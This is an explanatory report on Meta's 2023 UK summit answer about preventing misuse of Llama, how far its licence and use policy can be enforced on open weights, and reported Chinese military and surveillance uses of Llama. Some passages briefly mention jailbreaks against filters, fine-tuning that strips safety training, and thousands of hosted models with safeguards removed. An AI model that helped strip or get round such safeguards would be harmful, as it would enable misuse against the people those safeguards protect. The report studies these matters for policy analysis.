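# Meta's 2023 UK summit submission on preventing Llama misuse, and how its use policy held

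## What the UK government asked and what Meta answered

In October 2023 Meta published its answers to questions from the UK government about the safety of its artificial intelligence models. One question was about misuse, the deliberate use of a model for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation or other harm. Three months earlier Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for others to download and run on their own machines, where Meta could not monitor how they used it. To govern that use, Meta relied largely on a licence, an Acceptable Use Policy listing forbidden uses, and a Responsible Use Guide with advice for developers.

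### The request

In September 2023, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. They published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A seventh company, Inflection, joined late. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), a page on the summit website, links to all seven companies' policies.

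On the same day the government brought out a companion document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes good practice in nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, which means fixing in advance what safeguards a more capable model would need
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- model reporting and information sharing
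- security controls, including securing model weights
- reporting structures for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring model misuse
- controls and audits of training data

Six of these areas matched voluntary commitments that many of the companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The government suggested misuse and training data as additional areas.

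The companies wrote their answers before the government published this list. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's text to 20 October, a week earlier. Anyone who judges the answers against the list is therefore using a standard the companies may not have seen in its final form.

### Open weights and API access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then see what customers ask, block requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. OpenAI (2023) told the UK that it worked this way and distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to its partner Microsoft.

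A developer that releases a model with open weights lets others download the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run it privately, and the copy keeps working whatever the developer later decides. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Developers use fine-tuning for safety. Meta's *Building generative AI responsibly* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model with instructions that make unwanted responses less likely. Someone who has the weights can use the same technique to undo that effect.

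Meta offered Llama for download, but it also ran its own service on the model. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) explains that Meta AI, the chat assistant in its apps, was built on Llama 2. People used the assistant through Meta's own services, so much of what Meta told the UK about reports and reviews applies to it and not to downloaded copies of Llama.

### The six practices on misuse

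Under "Preventing and monitoring model misuse" the UK government set out six practices:

1. Identify and monitor misuse. Companies would study how people misuse their own models and those of others, publish figures such as the number of users banned, and decide how long to keep usage logs.
2. Filter what goes into the model and what comes out, and harden the filters against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round them.
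3. Take other measures against harmful outputs, such as fine-tuning, standing instructions to the model, or generating several answers and showing only the least harmful.
4. Restrict API access for individual users who behave suspiciously, with warnings, limits, bans, identity checks and a right of appeal.
5. Prepare for the worst case, including rapid rollback to an earlier version or complete withdrawal of the model, and rehearse it.
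6. Keep assessing whether the safeguards work and what they cost legitimate users in privacy and freedom.

The government wrote that the section focuses on models that companies offer through APIs, a caveat that matters a good deal for Meta. It said that developers of open models usually have less oversight of downstream use, so many of the methods for higher-risk models are unavailable to them. They can still take steps such as "endeavouring to enforce open-source model licences". The government also stressed that the document was not policy that companies had to enact, and that it was not recommending any particular combination of practices.

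The caveat excuses an open-weights developer from some of the list and gives licence enforcement as the only example of what it can still do. The option it most clearly loses is withdrawing a model. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the chairs acknowledged that open models help transparency and research, but concluded that nobody can withdraw one that has dangerous capabilities.

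### "See response above"

AGORA holds an unofficial plain-text copy of the submission, which it collected in September 2024. In that copy, the section on misuse is headed "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", and Meta (2023) answered only "See response above."

Meta's heading differs from the one in the government's list. OpenAI used the same words as Meta, and so did Google DeepMind (2023), in a heading that also covered vulnerability reporting. Most likely, all three copied the wording from Donelan's September letter. If so, the government had asked Meta about watching for misuse after release, and only later widened the topic to include prevention. That would make it easier to excuse the lack of preventive measures under this heading, but not the lack of monitoring, which the government had asked about.

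The response above is Meta's section on vulnerabilities found after a model's release. It begins with Meta's own products, where users can report a response or image they consider unsafe. People at Meta check whether the reported content breaks company policy, and Meta uses the results in further training. For Llama 2, Meta listed four reporting channels: a page for problems with the model, a form for risky content it generates, a page for bugs and security concerns, and an email address for violations of the Acceptable Use Policy or unlicensed uses of Llama.

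All four reporting channels depend on someone outside Meta noticing a problem and reporting it. Meta did not explain who reads the reports of policy violations, what happens to violators, or how many reports had arrived in the three months since release. It also did not mention any effort of its own to look for misuse.

OpenAI's answer under the same heading was short and also lacked figures, but it did describe proactive investigation, internal measures to detect unexpected kinds of abuse, and processes for responding. These things are far easier for a company that serves its model through an API. Still, Meta could have described searching public sites for altered versions of Llama or following up complaints, neither of which requires control of the weights.

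Meta discussed the Acceptable Use Policy and the Responsible Use Guide in another part of the submission, "Model reporting and information sharing". It listed them among the "artefacts" it had released with Llama 2 to help outsiders understand the model, alongside a research paper and a model card (a technical summary of a model's design and intended uses). Meta said it did not want to restrict users unduly but did want them to act responsibly, so it had drawn up a list of prohibited uses and made it part of the licence. It described the Guide at greater length than the policy. Meta thus presented its main rules against misuse as a transparency measure and did not explain how it would enforce them.

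The most substantial safety work in Meta's submission appears under model evaluations. Employees, contractors and outside firms had tested whether Llama 2 would help with criminal planning, human trafficking and other harms. Meta had also submitted the model to a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. Llama 2 was also tested for whether it could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called the findings from those tests "marginal" and said it had mitigated them.

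The table sets the government's six practices beside everything relevant in the submission, whatever heading Meta put it under.

| UK practice | Downloaded Llama 2 | Meta's own AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and monitor misuse | Channels for outside reports; no monitoring by Meta | People review in-app reports; software and staff review some chats |
| Input and output filters | Advice to developers in the Guide | No description |
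| Other measures against harmful outputs | Red teaming and safety fine-tuning before release; advice on further fine-tuning | Training that uses feedback and limits disclosure of private information |
| User-based access restrictions | Download on request; prohibited uses in the licence and policy | No description |
| Rollback or withdrawal | No description | No description |
| Continual review of safeguards | General statements that testing and feedback continue | Feedback from users; advice from youth and safety councils |

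The chat review in the first row comes from Meta's section on data. Meta said the review was meant to keep personal information out of the model's answers and to improve performance, so it counts only loosely as misuse monitoring. The strongest entry for downloaded Llama is safety fine-tuning, which Meta completed before releasing the model. The other entries are advice, rules and channels for complaints.

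### How reviewers judged it

A group of 15 academics and specialists, led from Cambridge, scored the companies' answers within days. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) divided the government's document into 42 practices and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%) and Amazon (58%). Meta came last with 48%, or about 40 points. The reviewers praised Meta's section on research but said it had lost points mainly on misuse and on security controls, including the securing of weights.

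They also quoted the government's caveat about open models in full, so a reader could object that they had marked Meta down for failing to do what an open-weights developer cannot do. Misuse accounts for only six practices, or 12 points, so it cannot explain all of Meta's shortfall. Even if Meta had scored zero on those practices and was then given full marks for them, its total would have been 62%, ahead of Amazon but still well behind the other four. Open release may also explain some of the remaining gap, since the security section deals with keeping weights secret.

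The review has other weaknesses, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues invited criticism of it. They described the practices as ones that companies "should be following", which is firmer than anything the government wrote. They also gave every practice equal weight. All six companies met the practice on conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that its wording was too loose. None met the one on preparing for rollback and withdrawal, so Meta did no worse there than its competitors. The most important weakness is that the scores measure what companies wrote. Anthropic, for example, lost points because it had apparently misread a question about training data.

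Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, reached the same verdict on Meta using a different criterion. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, each ranked the six companies by how good their policies were, whether or not they matched the government's list. They disagreed about the order higher up, but both put Meta last, far behind Amazon. Gray's summary was that Meta "believes in open source" and was "fighting the brief at several points".

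Soares gave Meta a low mark partly because he thinks publishing weights already does more harm than good. On the misuse question, he thought monitoring was reasonable but doubted it would do much against the worst risks. Gray warned that a written policy gives a reader little to assess unless the company resists the question or answers it badly, and that a serious judgement needs the company's track record. This warning also applies to the Cambridge scores.

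Later reviewers have had the same difficulty with fuller documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit, and finds many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

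Meta defended its approach at the end of the section that "See response above" refers to. It wrote that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the past decade, and that thousands of outside contributors had helped make its systems safer. It argued that when more people look at a model, they find its risks sooner, and that a wide community improves it faster than one company could. Meta accepted that not every model is suitable for an open licence.

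The government also thought that open access could bring more public scrutiny and testing, but it limited the point to "low-risk models". The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Llama 2 was low-risk. Meta's weapons tests are evidence that it was, and if a model adds little to what a criminal can already do, the lack of monitoring matters less. But Meta gave no criterion for deciding when a future model would be too dangerous to release. The argument about scrutiny also works better for accidental flaws than for misuse. A researcher who finds a fault in Llama has good reason to report it, but someone who downloads Llama to run a fraud does not, and Meta was relying on the licence and the Acceptable Use Policy to prevent that kind of misuse.

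## How the Llama rules are supposed to stop misuse

Meta released Llama 2 with a licence and a use policy that bind users, and a guide that only advises them. None of these documents technically restricts the model, so they work only if users choose to follow them or someone makes users comply.

### The Community License

Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) is a contract between Meta and anyone who uses the model. A person accepts it by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of Llama 2. In return, they get a free, worldwide right to run, copy, alter and pass on the model.

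That right comes with conditions. Users must obey the law, including trade rules, and follow the Acceptable Use Policy. Clause 1.b.iv makes the policy part of the licence, so breaking the policy breaches the licence. Anyone who passes on Llama 2, or a version they have altered, must include a copy of the licence (clause 1.b.i). Users also agree to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

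Under clause 6, Meta "may terminate" the agreement if a user breaches any of its terms, and the user must then delete Llama 2 and stop using it. Meta can choose whether to act on misuse, and it relies on the offender to delete the model. Meta is stricter about its own legal risk, since a user who sues, alleging that Llama infringes their intellectual property, loses the licence automatically on the day they file. Clause 7 gives the courts of California jurisdiction over all disputes.

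Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users need a separate licence to use Llama 2, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) explained that the count is for June 2023, the calendar month before release, so a company that passed the threshold later would not need one. The clause keeps Llama 2 from Meta's largest rivals unless Meta agrees. It does little to prevent misuse because it applies according to a company's size, not its plans for the model.

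### The Acceptable Use Policy

In Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or allow others to use it, for four groups of purposes:

1. Breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Examples include terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, discrimination in jobs or housing, unlicensed medical or legal practice, and malware.
2. Activities that risk death or bodily harm, such as military uses, illegal weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery.
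3. Deceiving people, through fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews or passing off the model's output as human.
4. Failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system.

The military clause, 2a, covers "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and "use for materials or activities that are subject to" the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US State Department's export rules for defence goods. The clause names no country, so in 2023 it applied to the US armed forces as much as to any other. Meta introduced the list with the word "including", so the more natural reading is that any military use counts as a harmful activity. But because the clause sits under the heading about death and bodily harm, an army that used Llama to translate supply lists might argue that it had broken no rule.

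This list is long by industry standards. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, went through 30 developers' policies line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions. Meta had 44 of them, tied with Stability AI for the most among the 12 developers that release weights. Meta was also one of only seven developers that explicitly banned weapons-related content. Open developers averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for closed ones. Klyman offers several possible reasons, including that many open developers share standard licences, and that they often cannot enforce their policies against individual users, so adding a prohibition is little burden to them. If the second reason is right, the length of Meta's list is weak evidence of how much control it has.

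### The Responsible Use Guide

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) is for developers who build products on Llama 2. Meta recommends safeguards at four stages:

- **Choosing a use case.** Developers should work out who could be harmed by the product, for example through an internal risk assessment.
- **Fine-tuning.** They should write a content policy, prepare suitable data, train the model to follow the policy, and then test it, including by red teaming.
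- **Filtering inputs and outputs.** They can block certain prompts, screen answers with word lists or classifiers, and set consequences for users who repeatedly break the rules.
- **Reporting and transparency.** They should let users flag bad answers, review those reports along with samples of output, and tell people about the system's risks and limits.

Fine-tuning matters because Meta released Llama 2 both with safety training and as a pretrained model without it. For the pretrained model, Meta wrote only that "we recommend tuning it" to make unsafe output less likely, and a developer who ignores that recommendation does not breach the licence.

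The same is true of nearly everything in the Guide. Meta called its contents best practices for developers to evaluate in their own context, and the licence incorporates the policy but not the Guide. The Guide and the policy overlap in places. For instance, Meta advises developers not to imply that an AI agent is human, and the policy prohibits presenting Llama's output as human-generated. But no clause requires developers to filter prompts, test for abuse or read users' reports.

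New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary from a US think tank, criticised Meta for placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers while giving them too few specifics. It pointed out that Meta spent only a paragraph on defining the use case, although a narrow product is much easier to protect. For example, a chatbot that answers only questions about colleges can refuse everything else. More detail would have helped well-meaning developers whose customers might abuse a product, but it would not have stopped developers who wanted to misuse Llama themselves.

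### Enforcing the rules, step by step

To stop misuse, Meta has to state a rule, get the user to agree to it, detect a breach, identify who committed it, end the licence or sue, and make sure the use stops.

A company can state the rule as easily for open weights as for an API, but if it runs the API, it can also build the rule into filters that reject forbidden requests. A downloaded model has only the safeguards that came with it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that there is currently no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of openly released weights.

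Getting agreement is still fairly easy at the official source. API customers normally accept terms when they open an account. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, Meta asks people to log in and share their contact details before downloading Llama 2. But anyone who has the files can pass them on. Some distributors include the licence, as its terms require. Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, attaches it to its copy of Llama 2, and the page shows a count of 6.9 million, presumably downloads. Someone who gets the files from a source that omits the licence hasn't clicked to accept it, so Meta would have to persuade a court that using the model amounted to agreement.

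Misuse is much harder to detect with open weights, because Meta has no logs of what people do with their own copies. When another company hosts the model, that company may see the requests, but Meta generally does not. Meta can learn of misuse only from outside reports or from what users publish, such as a research paper that mentions the model. It is unlikely to notice a criminal group that uses its own copy privately.

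Even when Meta learns of a breach, it may not know who was responsible. An API request comes from an account, which the operator can investigate and block. For downloaded copies, Meta has the contact details people gave when they used the official channel, but these may be false. A fraudulent email written with Llama does not show which copy produced it, and Meta has no record of people who got the model from a third party.

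If Meta identifies someone misusing a model through its API, it can end their contract and access together. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Meta reserves the right to revoke access to its Llama API without notice. Meta also offers a newer model through an API (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026), so it now has this control over some of its models. With open weights, Meta can tell the user to delete the files but cannot check that they have done so, and it has to sue if they carry on.

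Meta could sue for breach of contract or for copyright infringement. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright would also reach someone who got Llama third-hand. However, Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, which a court could regard as purely functional. They add that contract claims might then fail as well, because federal copyright law can override state law that creates similar rights. They think terms against harmful use are more likely to survive than terms against competition, but doubt that either would hold up. No court had tested the question when they wrote. Klyman reports similar doubts about copyright in models.

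The rules are also hard to enforce against users abroad. A California court's judgment has little effect on a defendant with no money or business in the United States, unless a court in their own country agrees to enforce it. Foreign state bodies, such as the Chinese military institutes whose researchers reportedly built on Llama, are especially hard to reach through the courts. An API operator, by contrast, can close a foreign account as quickly as an American one.

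The last step is to stop the use. Winning a case against one user would not stop others from running their copies. Meta can also ask hosting sites to take copies down. In March 2023, the code-hosting site GitHub applied a copyright notice from Meta to a network of 403 linked repositories (Meta, 2023). Removal makes a file harder for new users to find, but people who have already downloaded it keep it.

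API access does not guarantee enforcement either. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of closed models, and concludes that closed developers probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. But those developers have a chance to notice such attempts and respond, which Meta does not have when someone runs a private copy of Llama.

### Enforcement in practice

There is no known public case of Meta ending a Llama licence or suing anyone over misuse of the model. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought financial penalties or a court order under terms like Llama's. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts on platforms, which does not stop someone who has downloaded the model from using it.

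The closest thing to an enforcement case is a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, a small group that distributed altered versions of Llama. A firm representing Meta sent the notice, and the project removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a brief second-hand account that was online by May 2026. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* adds that the legal claims were not fully public, and its suggestion that they rested on the licence is a guess. It is therefore unclear whether Meta objected to harmful use, the alterations or something else, such as missing attribution.

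If these accounts are right, a letter was enough to make an identifiable group comply, even though the letter's legal basis is uncertain. But the project also set up a mirror in Germany and began working to keep its other models available without depending on any one provider.

Hosting companies have a mixed record as well. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models from various developers with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November.

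Meta may also do things in private, such as writing to offenders or asking hosts for help. Outsiders cannot tell, because it does not disclose how it enforces the policy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they publish. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* assessed what Meta had disclosed about its then-current Llama 4 models. These are the marks that bear on misuse:

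| What the index looks for | Meta's mark |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 1 |
| Advice on responsible use | 1 |
| Who may use the model | 1 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 1 |
| Amount of use through each main channel | 0 |
| How it handles reports of misuse | 0 |
| How it enforces the policy | 0 |
| How often it enforces the policy | 0 |

Meta got full marks for publishing rules but no points for disclosing how it enforces them. The index measures disclosure, so a zero does not prove that Meta never enforces the policy. Yet open release cannot excuse the two zeros on enforcement, because Stanford CRFM also gives those points to a developer that states that it does not enforce its policy, and Meta did not state that.

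Such silence was common when Meta made its UK submission. Klyman notes in a blog post with the same title as the study that only three of the ten companies in the 2023 index disclosed how they enforced their policies. Meta has still continued to cite its rules to governments. Henderson and Lemley recount that when a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to its responsible use guides and Acceptable Use Policy.

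### The case for the rules

The best argument for these rules is that most Llama users are not criminals or foreign armies. Many are companies with assets, reputations and cautious lawyers. Klyman expects private companies to comply even if the developer never enforces the policy, because a breach carries legal risk. The doubts about copyright do not remove that risk, because until a court rules, a company that ignores the licence cannot be sure it would win. Individuals with no interest in prohibited content may also follow a clear rule without being forced to. A ban on military use could therefore deter a defence contractor from using Llama while having no effect on a hostile army.

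The rules also spread with the model. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence by the time of Klyman's study. Cloud companies that run Llama for customers can see and block use that Meta cannot, and the promise not to "allow others" to misuse the model gives them a reason to do so. But Klyman found little evidence that they enforce developers' policies. Each developer has a different list of prohibitions, and a cloud company that offers many models would have to apply them all.

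Finally, a written rule gives Meta a clause to cite when it asks a host to remove a model or tells a company to stop. Its case would be weaker if it had released Llama without conditions. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers lose a tool against misuse if courts refuse to enforce their terms, but they would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. Public authorities can then act against the misuser regardless of the licence. In August 2024, for example, a lawsuit in the name of the people of California sought penalties from a company called Sol Ecom under state business law. The complaint described how people had altered open image generators to make intimate images without consent.

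## The reported Chinese military use of Llama

The best-known test of Meta's rules came on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built an intelligence tool on Llama. The report, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, drew on Chinese academic papers and on analysts who follow them. Its main example was a model called ChatBIT.

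### What the researchers built

Six researchers described ChatBIT in June 2024 in a journal published by a PLA university. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three of them at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University, both civilian institutions. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Reuters counted three institutions, which is correct if the Academy counts as one.

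The researchers wanted a model for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). They wrote that existing language models made up too much information to be used for this directly. So they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them to make a chatbot for military questions. They said they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

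Fine-tuning of this kind can take little computing power. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, cites the ChatBIT paper when explaining low-rank adaptation. In this method, developers leave the original weights unchanged and train only small matrices added to the model's layers.

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The paper's abstract gives a more specific and less impressive result. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one model, Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These metrics measure how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a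 reference answer, usually on a scale that runs to 100.

These scores only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with a right one. The 90% figure is a claim about Vicuna's general ability, which Cheung qualifies with "allegedly". Cheung also gives an example from the paper in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but a single example is weak evidence.

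There is no public evidence that the PLA ever used ChatBIT. The researchers did not say whether it was in service, Reuters could not confirm what it could do, and China's defence ministry did not reply to questions.

### Which Llama they used

Published versions of the Reuters report disagree about the base model. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, an excerpt on a news site, calls it "an earlier Llama 13B". The Japan Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B". A third version dates the release of Llama 2 13B to February 2023, which is wrong because Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 on 18 July 2023.

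The base model was much more likely the first Llama than Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", the original model's name, although Llama 2 had been out for almost a year when their paper appeared. Haver (2025) also calls it "Llama 13B" in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the US security company Recorded Future. Cheung says the researchers used Llama 2, but cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the first Llama. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, also names Llama 2 but gives no separate evidence. Some doubt remains because Zhang and colleagues may have shortened the name "Llama 2".

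The terms that applied depend on which version of Llama was used. Meta introduced the Acceptable Use Policy with Llama 2, so it did not cover the first Llama. That model had its own contract, the *LLaMA License Agreement*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) quotes Meta's statement that it would give researchers access case by case.

| | First Llama | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2023 | July 2023 |
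| Terms | LLaMA License Agreement | Community License and Acceptable Use Policy |
| Official access | Researchers approved by Meta | Almost anyone who accepted the licence |
| Permitted purposes | Non-commercial research | Research and business, within the policy |
| Military use | Banned outright | Banned, in a list of activities that risk death or bodily harm |
| Surveillance | Banned, including research on it | No explicit ban |
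| After a breach | Licence ends automatically | Meta may end the licence |

Both contracts forbade military use, the older one more plainly. The ban on "military purposes" applied regardless of any risk of injury, so an army could not argue that its use was harmless. The researchers could not have defended their work as only research either, because the licence limited even research to non-military ends.

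But if ChatBIT was built on the first Llama, it is evidence about an earlier, stricter arrangement in which Meta chose who could download the model. The policy that Meta described to the UK government came with Llama 2, so ChatBIT is not direct evidence about that policy. The earlier arrangement also failed to keep the weights from the military. How the researchers got their copy is not publicly known, but the first Llama leaked online within weeks of its release.

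### What Meta could do about it

Developers of open-weight models can rarely detect or trace a breach this easily. The researchers named the model and stated its military purpose in the abstract of a published paper, which also listed their own names and employers. Someone searching Chinese journals for "LLaMA" could have found it without access to usage logs.

Even so, the case became widely known only four to five months later, through Reuters and a study by Cheung published the same day. Reuters also quoted Cheung as an analyst, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Neither account suggests that Meta had found the paper first. Meta's known response began after a journalist asked it questions, and its reporting channels for Llama 2 similarly depend on outsiders noticing a problem.

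Once Meta knew of the use, it could have written to the six researchers and their institutions to say that they had no right to use Llama. It would not have needed to terminate the older licence, because the breach had already ended it. Meta could also have sued in San Mateo County, California, the venue for disputes under that licence, but a judgment there would have had little effect on a Chinese military academy. A takedown request would have helped only if the researchers had posted ChatBIT for download, and there is no sign that they had.

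Meta told Reuters that the use was not allowed. Three days later it announced that US defence and security bodies could use Llama, a change that Fortune (2024) contrasted with the licence's existing ban on military use. There is no public record of a letter, a lawsuit or any other step against the ChatBIT researchers, and none of these would have disabled their copy of Llama.

### Jamming, war games and policing

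Other Chinese papers are more directly relevant to the Llama 2 rules. Pomfret and Pang found one in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. The United States has designated AVIC, a state aircraft maker, as having PLA ties.

According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the broad settings for jamming an enemy radar, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment as the opponent reacted. In a simulation, adding Llama raised the system's reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent. These scores measure success by rules that the researchers wrote, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform on a real aircraft facing a real radar.

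The radar-jamming work is a clearer breach than ChatBIT, though, because there is no dispute about which model was used, the Acceptable Use Policy applied to it, and jamming radar in air combat is military by any reading. Cheung dates the paper to October 2024, so outsiders found it within weeks. Cheung also cites an August 2024 conference paper from an institute under NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer under US sanctions. The institute's researchers were exploring the use of Llama 2 to control simulated troops in war games.

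The third use Reuters reported was in policing. A June 2024 paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. Cheung says the intended tasks were pulling information out of reports, summarising incidents and sorting them by type, and that researchers were studying such methods in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

It is much less certain that this broke Meta's rules. The first Llama's licence banned surveillance, and that ban would probably have covered a system that reads social media posts and surveillance transcripts. Meta left the ban out of the Acceptable Use Policy for Llama 2. A police force that used Llama 2 to summarise incident reports, and had legal authority to hold the data, might not have broken any rule.

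### The argument over the report

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that the PLA had no authorisation to use Llama and that any such use broke the company's acceptable use policy. She was right about the authorisation whichever model the researchers used, but she probably cited the wrong document for the breach. Few people thought Meta had given the PLA permission. The report raised the broader question of whether withholding permission made any difference, and on that Meta said only that it took measures to prevent misuse.

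Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether the researchers had achieved much. She called their 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most such models. But those trillions go into building a model from scratch, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and Vicuna's developers had made their chatbot from about 70,000 conversations, according to Ballard Spahr. If anything, the small dataset shows how much work Llama had saved the researchers. The paper's own results better support Pineau's doubt, since its model beat another Llama chatbot by only a few points.

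William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists work so closely with American ones. The center had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. This is a good reason not to expect any licence to hold back Chinese military AI as a whole, but Llama may still have been useful to the PLA. Researchers at several military and defence institutes chose it when Chinese models were already available, presumably because it saved them time or worked better for their purpose.

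Later that month, the AI policy publication Transformer argued in *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* that the policy "has no teeth", since Meta cannot take back a model from anyone who misuses it. The writer asked Meta how it enforced its terms and how often, got no reply, and could find no public case of enforcement. Cheung similarly called the restrictions "paper tigers".

Transformer's criticism of Meta's use policies is right about the PLA. The breach was public and the offenders were named, yet they faced no visible consequences. But Transformer goes too far in calling the policies "simply theatre", because a company with lawyers and American customers has reasons to obey them that a Chinese military institute lacks.

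### The PLA's later choice of models

Meta's public objection did not visibly deter even the people it concerned. On 13 December 2024, six weeks after the Reuters report, Geng Guotong's institute filed a patent application that named him first among the inventors. Haver found it among several filings by PLA bodies. The application proposes fine-tuning a general language model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, and lists Llama and Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen as possible choices. An application that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology filed two months earlier repeatedly refers to Llama 2 and Code Llama in describing a system for processing satellite images.

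Naming a model in a patent application does not prove that anyone ran it. Haver did not test the technical claims in these documents, and warns that people who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. But the filings show that PLA researchers were willing to name Llama in public documents, which suggests they did not fear Meta's licence.

Haver also found an earlier announcement by DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor. In October 2023, the month Meta answered the UK government, DataExa announced that the platform on which it had developed a "military large model" included Llama. It is unclear how much Llama contributed, because a video from the following month indicates that the product's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, a Chinese model.

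By 2025 the PLA had shifted its attention to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records by late May 2025, the earliest from February. Some of those references come from the same document, so the number of purchases is smaller. DeepSeek appeared significantly more often than Qwen or ChatGLM. Haver judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly.

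This supports Hannas's view, since the PLA now had capable models that no American licence covered, but it doesn't show that Meta's policy caused the change. The rise in references followed DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025, and Haver gives no comparable count for Llama to show whether its use fell. Haver also says it is unclear how far the PLA will rely on such tools for intelligence, or how well they will work.

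### Surveillance and propaganda

OpenAI, one of Meta's competitors, reported evidence of Llama in a suspected surveillance tool. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators were promoting a system for monitoring social media. According to their sales material, the system looked for calls to join protests about human rights in China and passed the findings to Chinese authorities. One operator asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. The model named most often in the code was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, running through Ollama.

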